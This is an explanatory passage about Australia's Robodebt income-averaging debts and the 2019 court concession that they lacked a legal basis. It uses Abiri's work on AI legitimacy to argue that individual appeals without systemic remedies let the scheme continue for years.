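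The government gave up the method only in November 2019, when it conceded in the Federal Court that a debt based on averaging had no proper legal basis. By then it had unlawfully claimed more than A$1.7 billion from about 433,000 people.

A better explanation, such as "We assumed that you earned the same amount every fortnight", would have removed the first obstacle. Anyone with irregular work would have seen the fault at once. More people would probably have objected, and some would have realized that they didn't owe the money. But they would still have needed their old payslips, and each successful appeal would have cancelled only one person's debt.

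Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, argues that people need accessible ways to challenge a decision, impartial review, and remedies that correct the rule as well as the individual outcome. The tribunal hearing Robodebt appeals could correct individual outcomes, but nobody made the agency apply the tribunal's reasoning to everyone else. Journalists and welfare groups had explained the averaging error publicly by early 2017, but the scheme continued for almost three more years.
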